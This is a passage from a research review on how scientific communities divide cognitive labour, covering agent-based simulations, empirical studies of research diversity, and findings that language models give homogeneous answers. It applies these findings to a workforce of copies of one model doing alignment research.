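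- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and pick a new direction when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight patches around them and move to the best one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own.
- Mavericks also look around them, but prefer patches that nobody has visited, provided that they are not going downhill.

In the published results, mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. After 200 steps, 400 mavericks had explored 90% of the two hills, compared with 17% for 400 followers. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks explored more themselves and also stimulated followers to explore. They recommended a mixed community, although a community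 made up entirely of mavericks did better in their own results. They wanted to include followers because a maverick probably costs more, which the model leaves out.

Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers had a different fault. The code let them move to a visited patch as good as their own, when the rule required a better one, so a follower on flat ground would step forward, step back to the patch it had just left, and go on like this forever. The corrected program gave very different results for groups of ten:

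| Rule | Found both peaks, 2009 | Average steps, 2009 | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

With 200 agents, mavericks still explored more of the hills in 200 steps than followers did (51% against 29%), but controls, which paid no attention to other agents, explored 84%. Mavericks also no longer stimulated followers to explore more. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% with 50 mavericks among them, so the mixed group's gain came entirely from the mavericks.

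Alexander and colleagues also distinguish epistemic coordination, where researchers work on different things, from cognitive diversity, where they have different ways of choosing what to work on. Kitcher's and Strevens's models address only coordination. To show that a community can coordinate well without cognitive diversity, Alexander and colleagues designed a "swarm" whose members all follow one rule. In its best version, each member steers away from anyone who comes too close. A swarm of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 steps, against 41 for controls, 52 for followers and 54 for mavericks. The comparison isn't exact, because only swarm members climb by occasional flashes of insight about where the peak lies, but it shows that identical searchers can spread out well.

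A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to search. Alexander and colleagues tried a harder one, in which a scientist holds a set of yes-or-no beliefs and the value of each belief depends on several others. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep the change if it helps. When the dependencies were random, adopting one another's improvements made no real difference to the quality of the final result, since a change that helps one set of beliefs may harm another. When the dependencies followed a regular pattern, sharing improvements made the search much faster. With 96 beliefs, each depending on eight others, it cut the average from 995 steps to 253. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can know which kind of landscape a real field has, and this is a good reason not to base advice about organising research on any one simulation.

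Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, nonetheless defends the idea that a mixture of strategies helps, using a model with different rules. Thoma points out that the followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model often repeat work, which is pointless when only the first visit to a patch counts. In Thoma's version nobody duplicates work on purpose. Explorers go to the unvisited patch farthest from other people's work, and extractors go to the unvisited patch closest to the best thing someone else has found.

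The outcome depended on how far scientists could see and move. When they could reach only neighbouring patches, a group of 40 explorers found 15% of the total significance in 50 rounds, while an even mixture found 8%. At ranges of three patches or more, mixtures did best. At a range of ten, their results also varied less. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points for groups with 40% explorers and 12.5 for groups of only extractors. But when everyone could see and reach the whole grid, progress slowed again, apparently because extractors left the lower hill as soon as someone found the higher one.

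### Sharing results too soon

In the landscape models, a researcher learns an approach's true worth by trying it once. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) instead models researchers whose results depend partly on luck. They choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses whichever method currently seems better, then revises that opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Using the familiar method provides no evidence about the new one, so if a run of bad luck wrongly convinces everyone that the new method is worse, they stop trying it and never discover the mistake.

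In Zollman's model, small communities settled on the better method more often, but more slowly, when each member heard from only two neighbours than when each heard from all the others.

In a simple example, a familiar method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but researchers know only that the new method's success rate is either 60% or 40%. Ten researchers each start out 60% confident that the new method is better, and each tries it once a round as long as their confidence is at least 50%. If they pool their results and only four of the first ten trials succeed, their confidence falls to 40% and they all give up. The chance of four or fewer successes in the first round is 17%, and the chance that the group eventually gives up is 27%. If the researchers never communicate, each has a 44% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is only 0.03%. However, four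 or five of them will probably abandon the better method for good unless the others eventually share their results.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman connected this with the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman found that strong initial opinions can also keep a community from giving up on a method too early, because people who hold them keep testing it after others have lost faith in it. In the example, a researcher who began 90% confident would still be 80% confident after the bad first round. Strong opinions and sparse communication each helped, but together they could keep a community divided for too long.

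Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the model's parameters and found Zollman's effect only where learning is hard because the community is small, each round brings few trials, and the two methods hardly differ. Elsewhere, full communication was about as reliable and faster, so they advised against cutting communication as a general policy. In the example, likewise, the chance that researchers wrongly abandon the new method falls from 27% to under 2% if 100 researchers pool one trial each, or if ten pool ten each.

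### What carries over to copies

None of these simulations includes a language model, so applying them to copies requires inference. They do show that researchers can spread out without differing from one another, since Kitcher's prize-seekers are identical and so are the members of the swarm.

Copies could probably spread out too, since a planner can tell five of them to use method A and five to use method B. Human science has no such planner; *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, a survey of such models, describes the coordination among scientists as neither planned nor explicit. A planner could also move six copies to B at once, overcoming the critical-mass problem that leaves large communities stuck in Kitcher's model.

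A planner can assign copies of the same model only to methods it has thought of, and if the planner is also a copy, it may well overlook the same methods as the others. This is an inference from their shared weights, and no model of a research community tests it.

A second difference is that copies have no careers, so they gain nothing from credit for being first unless developers build in a reward for it. Without one, copies that each try to use the method most likely to work would presumably all choose A, like Kitcher's high-minded chemists. But a copy also loses no prestige by replicating someone else's result, and exploring should be easier to arrange. At a range of ten patches, Thoma found extractors more than four times as productive as explorers, and suggested that people may need fame or money to take on the less rewarding role. A planner could assign copies to explore, provided that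 they follow the instruction.

Without a planner or a reward, the copies' chance of success depends heavily on how they choose. They in effect share priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any results, so all ten may think A has a 0.6 chance of being right. If each picks the likelier method, they all pick A. If each picks at random, choosing A 60% of the time, their average chance of success is 94.0%, nearly as good as with a planned split. If each picks A 95% of the time, it is 69%. These figures come from applying the two-method example to copies and are not Kitcher's results. They suggest that a planner adds little when a model's unprompted choices are already varied, but a great deal when they are concentrated on one method.

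Copies can also read every result as soon as it appears, as everyone does in Zollman's fully connected communities. Shared priors make this riskier, because no copy starts out 90% confident and carries on after the rest have given up. But a workforce of thousands is much larger than the communities in which the effect appears, and it could run so many trials that bad luck would hardly matter. That conclusion is also an inference, and it doesn't apply to a mistake that all the copies share, because more trials would repeat the mistake.

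When the problem is bad luck rather than a shared mistake, a small change can fix it without anyone having to stop sharing results. In the example with ten researchers, suppose one copy is told to keep trying the new method whatever the pooled results suggest. Because the method works 60% of the time, that copy's successes will eventually outnumber its failures by enough to bring the other nine back to the method.

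## Human science: what variety of approach has been shown to do

In the models of the last two sections, variety helps because the modelers gave some agents a step or method that others lack. It is hard to test whether variety helps in real research, because no database records how scientists think. Studies rely on stand-ins, such as a person's field of training, the journals a paper cites, or the number of authors two papers share. Some of these come close to measuring cognitive diversity, but others measure demographic diversity or the novelty of a finished paper, which can be high even if its author thinks much like everyone else.

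### Outsiders who solve other fields' problems

The most direct test comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to research problems, usually after their own scientists have tried and failed to solve them. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, who solved 49 of them.

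Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed 320 people who had submitted solutions, asking them to rate how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%, after allowing for hours spent, familiarity with similar problems, and people's choice of which problems to attempt. Distance from a field is a reasonable stand-in for cognitive diversity. Jeppesen and Lakhani also estimated that women were 23.4% more likely to win than men. They treated gender as a sign of being outside the scientific establishment, so this result concerns demographic diversity.

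Both results are uncertain. Only 39 of the 320 had won, and seven of those winners were women. The effect of distance was barely significant, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The gender gap is smaller among everyone who submitted a solution: 9 of 113 women won (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

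The study doesn't support a causal claim either. Firms posted problems after their own experts had got stuck, so outsiders may have looked better than they would have on a fresh problem. But that is also when Hong and Page's model predicts that variety helps.

Of the winners, 72.5% said that their solution drew partly or wholly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. So outsiders often contributed by knowing that another field had an answer. Copies of one language model trained on the literature of many fields might be able to supply that knowledge without an outsider, provided that they look beyond the problem's own field.

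### More attempts at one problem

The best causal evidence concerns how many people try a problem, not how different they are. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers have 75 minutes to solve a set of problems and software scores their code. TopCoder divides entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people who compete directly with each other. Room size depends largely on chance, such as how many people sign up and then fail to appear, so comparing rooms that faced the same problem comes close to an experiment.

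Each extra rival lowered the room's average score by about five points, from a typical 283. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The best score was less affected, since each entrant adds another chance of an exceptional solution. Extra entrants still lowered the best score on problems of a single familiar type, but raised it on problems that combined several areas of knowledge.

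Two problems illustrate the difference. One asked how many playing cards a person could stack to build a bridge over the edge of a table. Solving it requires a standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. The other, on basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 solved it, and a competitor wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently.

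An invented example shows why the spread of results matters. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 15 entrants will on average be 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it. Suppose that five more entrants also lower everyone's score by 15 points:

| Standard deviation of scores | Gain in best score from more attempts | Loss from weaker effort | Net effect |
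|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | +6.6 | −15 | −8.4 |
| 200 points | +26.3 | −15 | +11.3 |

Copies of a model would presumably not try less hard because they had rivals, so they might avoid the loss. The gain, however, assumes that the attempts are independent. If each pair of attempts has correlation r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, the gain falls from 26.3 points to 13.2, so adding similar attempts still helps, but half as much.

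TopCoder's entrants were different people, but Boudreau and colleagues did not measure how much the entrants' thinking differed. The study supports making many attempts at an uncertain problem. It can't show how much of the benefit would remain if one programmer made all the attempts.

### Unusual combinations of ideas

Much of the other evidence comes from publication records, which allow very large samples but usually measure the novelty of what scientists produce. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked at which journals papers cite together, in a sample of 17.9 million articles. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review that uses the same measure, explains how it works. For each pair of journals, the researcher counts how often papers cite both in a given year, then compares this with the count after reshuffling citations at random while keeping each journal's totals the same:

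(observed count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts.

If papers cite two journals together 40 times, and reshuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair scores −3, which makes it an unusual combination.

*Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* summarizes a finding that papers had the best chance of becoming highly cited if most of their combinations of references were conventional and a small proportion were unusual. A related study by Wang and colleagues counted only pairs that no earlier paper had cited together. *Change of perspective*, a review of such methods, reports that the papers with the most new pairs in that study were over three times as likely to reach the top 1% by citations, given enough time for citations to build up. Both results are associations between a paper's novelty and its citations,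 so they don't show whether the papers' authors thought differently from their colleagues, or whether the unusual references caused the success.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, came closer to measuring differences between people. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents to build a model that predicts which keywords and cited journals will appear together in the following year's work. A paper is more surprising when the model gives its combination a lower probability. They also measured how far the researchers' earlier publications were from the field of the journal that published the paper, and called a long distance an "expedition". The table compares the most surprising biomedical papers with a random paper.

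| What was most surprising about the paper | Chance of reaching the top 10% by citations |
|---|---|
| Combination of keywords | 2 times as high |
| Combination of cited journals | 4 times as high |
| Both combinations | about 5 times as high |
| Authors' distance from the journal's field | 3.5 times as high |

The expedition measure is the closest to cognitive diversity. It predicted success better than the variety within each author's career or the mix of backgrounds in a team did. Together with the InnoCentive result, this suggests that bringing in someone from a distant field may help more than assembling a team with mixed backgrounds. Among patents, however, Shi and Evans found no significant link between expeditions and success.

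Shi and Evans sampled only published work, which is a serious limitation. A biologist who gets a paper into a physics journal has already convinced sceptical physicists, and failed expeditions don't appear in the data. The figures therefore describe unusual work that succeeded, not the average return from attempting it. Shi and Evans call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause advances.

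Citations may also undervalue some novel work. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* describes a "diversity–innovation paradox" found by Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in which members of underrepresented groups produce novel contributions at higher rates, but their work is less likely to win mainstream recognition. This finding links demographic diversity to novelty, but it doesn't establish that group membership causes either the novelty or the neglect. A laboratory that filtered ideas from copies of one model by how promising they looked to other copies might also undervalue novel ones, although no study here tests that.

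### Independent teams and reliable results

The evidence described so far concerns finding good ideas. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested whether independent teams also make fewer shared mistakes. It compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with results from LINCS L1000, a programme of automated experiments on thousands of compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the automated results pointed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

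Their main analysis covered 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent result in the automated data. For each claim, Danchev and colleagues measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references, and how far a few investigators dominated the work. They then estimated how the odds of replication change between the lowest and the highest value of each measure:

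| Measure | Odds of replication, highest value against lowest |
|---|---|
| Independence of authors | 6.3 times |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 times |
| Independence of the earlier work cited | 5.5 times |
| Dominance by a few investigators | 0.36 times |

A widely supported claim was about 45% more likely to replicate if it came from a decentralised community. If it came from a centralised one, it was about as likely to replicate as a claim made in only one paper.

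Papers with shared authors agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams, so the confirmations would have looked convincing. But the overlapping teams were right less often. The same risk arises when copies of one model check each other's work.

This finding is an association, and independent teams may have been drawn to claims that were easier to reproduce. It also isn't clear which kind of independence is important. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the other measures' effect, so they could not separate the effect of shared people from that of shared methods. This distinction matters for a workforce of copies because an operator can tell copies to use different methods but can't make them different researchers. If most of the benefit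 comes from varied methods, copies could obtain it.

### Duplication and crowding

Human scientists often make the same discovery independently, a pattern known as multiple discovery, so it would be wrong to compare copies of one model with an ideal field in which everyone has a different idea. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population and credited him with prompting the idea. People who read the same books and face the same puzzle may see the same next step.

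Duplication can be useful because a second discovery can confirm the first. But scientists seem to duplicate each other's work by accident more readily than they deliberately check it. In the drug and gene data, 89% of claims had support from only one paper, although some attempts to repeat them may have failed and gone unpublished.

Scientists also crowd into fashionable topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They identified the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly everything. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers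 introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

Lu and colleagues also followed authors who changed subfield. Of 918,862 such moves, 53.8% were into AI and 46.2% were into the two other categories, systems and theory. Some of the moves into systems and theory were out of AI, so the net flow into AI was smaller than the 53.8% suggests.

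Their main claim is that each breakthrough first produces new ideas and then uses them up. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counted once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and it "died" after three years below that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of active nouns eventually fell below the curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to its growth, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They think the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

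Researchers' attention does seem to have narrowed, but it is less certain that ideas are running out, because a new idea can have an old name. "Attention" and "transformer", for example, were ordinary nouns long before 2017. The study is also observational, so it can't show how computer science would have developed without the breakthroughs. Some crowding is sensible too, since in Kitcher's model most researchers should use the method most likely to work, and the Transformer worked extremely well. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, but they question whether enough variety survives to supply the next breakthrough.

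Keeping a neglected approach alive depends less on the average researcher than on the few who still work on it. If 98% of a field of 1,000 people follow the fashion, 20 are still doing something else. The neural-network approach that now dominates AI was a minority programme for decades, and Lu and colleagues note that most of the field had discarded it. If 1,000 copies of one model each chose a neglected approach 2% of the time, about 20 would also be working on it, but they might be a different 20 in every round unless an operator kept the same copies on it.

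These figures cover all of computer science. Alignment research is a much smaller field and may be more or less concentrated. The proper standard for judging a workforce of automated alignment researchers would be how evenly human alignment researchers are spread over method families. Lu and colleagues' subfield data can't show this because they sort papers only into AI, systems and theory.

### AI tools and the breadth of human science

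Human scientists increasingly use AI, which may be changing how widely they search. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model trained to recognise research that used AI identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

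To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used software that turns a paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. They found this contraction in all six sciences and in over 70% of more than two hundred subfields.

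The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, though the paper's abstract describes it as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. It doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much, which would be surprising when fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers building on the same earlier work cited each other 22% less when that work used AI. Across all the papers, pairs that cited the same work but not each other were usually further apart in content than pairs that also cited each other. But the closest of these unconnected pairs were 76.5% closer together than the closest connected pairs, which suggests that some teams were doing nearly the same research without knowing it.

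The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI needs data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted it most in areas where data were abundant, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Most of the AI in their sample was conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and their analysis of language models is preliminary. The study is therefore about people who chose topics to suit a tool, and it provides little evidence about which topics a language model would choose.

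*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel combinations of ideas and more citations, although the benefits depend on how researchers use it. This needn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because a thousand papers can each contain a new combination and still concern the same few topics. For the same reason, the novelty of copies' individual ideas would be poor evidence that the copies as a group are searching widely.

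AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a cleaner test because researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structures were unknown before the release with proteins whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so scientists moved towards less-studied proteins. The paper found no such shift in early drug development so far.

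AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, whereas the tools in Hao and colleagues' sample mostly worked best where information was already plentiful. If researchers choose problems on which a tool makes progress easy, the same technology can narrow the range of research in one field and broaden it in another.

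## Seventy language models given the same open-ended questions

When scientists use AI as a tool, they still decide what to look for. In a workforce of copies, the model supplies the ideas, so the breadth of the search depends on how much its answers vary on questions with many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this by asking more than 70 language models the same open-ended questions. They found that individual models tended to repeat a few typical answers, which is called mode collapse, and that different models tended to give the same ones.

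Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short queries that people had typed into a chatbot. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as having more than one good answer. The main experiments used 100 of these, including requests for a metaphor about time and for a description of a range of iPhone cases.

Each model answered every question 50 times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness. Software then turned each answer into an embedding, a point in space like those that Hao and colleagues used to compare papers. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity across all 1,225 pairs of answers was above 0.8.

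Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with each pair of models averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their iPhone descriptions shared the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each question. On average, those 50 came from about eight models.

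### Similar texts and similar ideas

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores largely measure something other than shared ideas. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and roughly a length, so their embeddings will be close even if their ideas differ. If the scores did measure shared ideas, they would be bad news for a mixed workforce as well as for a workforce of copies.

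Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from the original study and paired those that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of the original experiments. So the models do repeat ideas, but much less than a comparison with unrelated questions suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

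The metaphors for time are an example of this repetition. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers on a two-dimensional plot, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the answers and record what each compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest mentioned thieves, sculptors, glaciers, candles and dozens of other things.

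One idea dominated the answers, but others did appear. In the new set, "time is a book" appeared in seven of 750 answers. At that rate, about 250 samples would give a 90% chance of seeing it. This estimate is optimistic for copies of one model, because the rare comparisons came largely from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

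It is also unclear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring the distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different developers' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models were asked for unusual uses for an object, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' questions.

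Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also found that embeddings from different models moved 10% closer together between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgments of meaning, the distance between models had grown by 9.6%. Each model had also become more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. This repetition within each model is the more worrying trend for a workforce of copies, although Qiu and colleagues tracked it only in fairly small open models.

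### People given the same tests

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. For *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people recruited online and to seven models, each from a different developer. In the first test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. In the second, they start from a word and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind. In the third, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between two people's answers and between two models' answers.

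| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

When each answer was scored for originality by itself, the seven models did slightly better than people on the first and third tests and slightly worse on the second. A lack of ability therefore doesn't explain why the models' answers were less varied as a group.

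Part of the gap came from the way models write. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the first test, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size. The remaining gap is harder to dismiss and is the best evidence here that people vary more than models do. But it comes from models that are now old and tasks that need no expertise, and a random group of adults may vary more than a group of researchers with the same training.

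A test closer to research had a similar result but no human comparison. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four developers and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between those from different developers' models. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

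Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct items in a set. For ten hypotheses, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common. Taking the ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the score only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

The ten models' score of 3.6 could come from ten different hypotheses about one paper, so it doesn't mean they had fewer than four ideas between them. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas on the same question, and ten hypotheses that all have a similarity of 0.7 with one another get a Vendi score of 3.2. The test shows that ten models wrote only slightly more varied text than one model did, but it can't show how many ideas were in that text or whether ten scientists would have done better.

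### Why separate samples coincide

The similarity comes partly from the training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to similar architectures and training methods, and to web collections such as Common Crawl that many developers use. Any model that learns to predict this text will learn that people often compare time to a river. Models may also learn from one another's output, but Jiang and colleagues couldn't test this.

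Post-training then narrows the range of answers. Raters who compare two responses tend to favour the more familiar one, even when both are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) attributes the finding of this "typicality bias" to Zhang and colleagues (2025), and notes that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias.

A small bias can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

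p × e^(r/β),

where p is its old probability, r is the reward and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. If raters' taste for the familiar adds α × ln p to the reward, and answers are otherwise equally good, the new probability is proportional to p^(1 + α/β). Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the likely answers likelier and the rare ones rarer.

Suppose a model compares time to a river 50% of the time, to a thief 30% and to a weaver 20%. If α equals β, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, giving 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is three times β, the probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%. The chance that two copies choose the same comparison rises from 38% to 50% in the first case and to 76% in the second. The model can still produce the weaver comparison, but finding it now takes many more samples.

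Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for this loss in five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had received preference training, and the other had usually received only instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses). They simulated 150 people with each model and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with a word, for 199 words. A group counts as diverse if its members disagree with each other more than with themselves. Real people scored 15.8 on this measure, higher than any model. The preference-trained models mostly scored no higher than their counterparts, although one pair was an exception in some settings. In a second test, on which animals or politicians seem most alike, only a few models without preference training matched people.

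But preference training is not always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a version from every training stage. One line, Think, learned from worked solutions by two other AI models. Another, Instruct, started from Think's first stage and then learned from a wider range of sources. A third, RL-Zero, skipped both kinds of example and went straight to reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

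| Line | After training on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating two teachers, before any preference training. Instruct regained some variety from its broader training examples, then lost it again in the preference stage. Mode collapse therefore depends on the training data as well as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are even more varied than the data they should match.

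Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems, compared with 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models varied less overall but produced more variety among outputs that were good enough to use. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, while Think solved 93%.

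### Reinforcement learning and many attempts

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of methods that many copies of a model try. If training rewards only correct answers, a method that never succeeds during training gets no reward, and the usual method may displace one that seldom succeeds.

Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It concluded that the base models already had all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the trained models had lost some solutions that the base models could find given many attempts.

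In an invented example, a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 60% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48 on average and the base model solves 2. From about 80 attempts per problem, the base model solves more. A person who wants one good answer is better off with the trained model, but an operator running a thousand copies might prefer the base model or a mixture of the two, if there is a way to identify the correct answers.

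Karouzos and colleagues found a mild version of this crossover between two trained models. Think solved 87.7% of the programming problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct reached 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that this is a general limit. It agrees that standard training cannot get past the boundary, because the model has no successful attempts to learn from on the problems just beyond it. But it argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can enable the model to solve them. If so, the 2025 result comes from a common way of training models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

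### Mixing different models

Using several models instead of copies of one helps only if the models have different gaps and make different mistakes, and the similarity of their answers gives some reason to doubt that they do. Wenger and Kenett found that models from different developers were hardly more varied than models from one family. The average distance was 0.445 for the unrelated models and 0.441 for five of Meta's Llama models.

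Similar mistakes matter more than similar answers, because two good models should agree on questions they both get right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of the questions, and they would agree on 82%. If both are instead wrong on 5%, their errors have a correlation of 0.44. By the formula for the effective number, a panel of any number of such models would be worth no more than 2.3 independent ones.

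*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable, and that instruction tuning strengthens the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the same problem in many models of different sizes and architectures. If mistakes keep becoming more similar, switching to the best available models would improve ability but make their agreement less informative.

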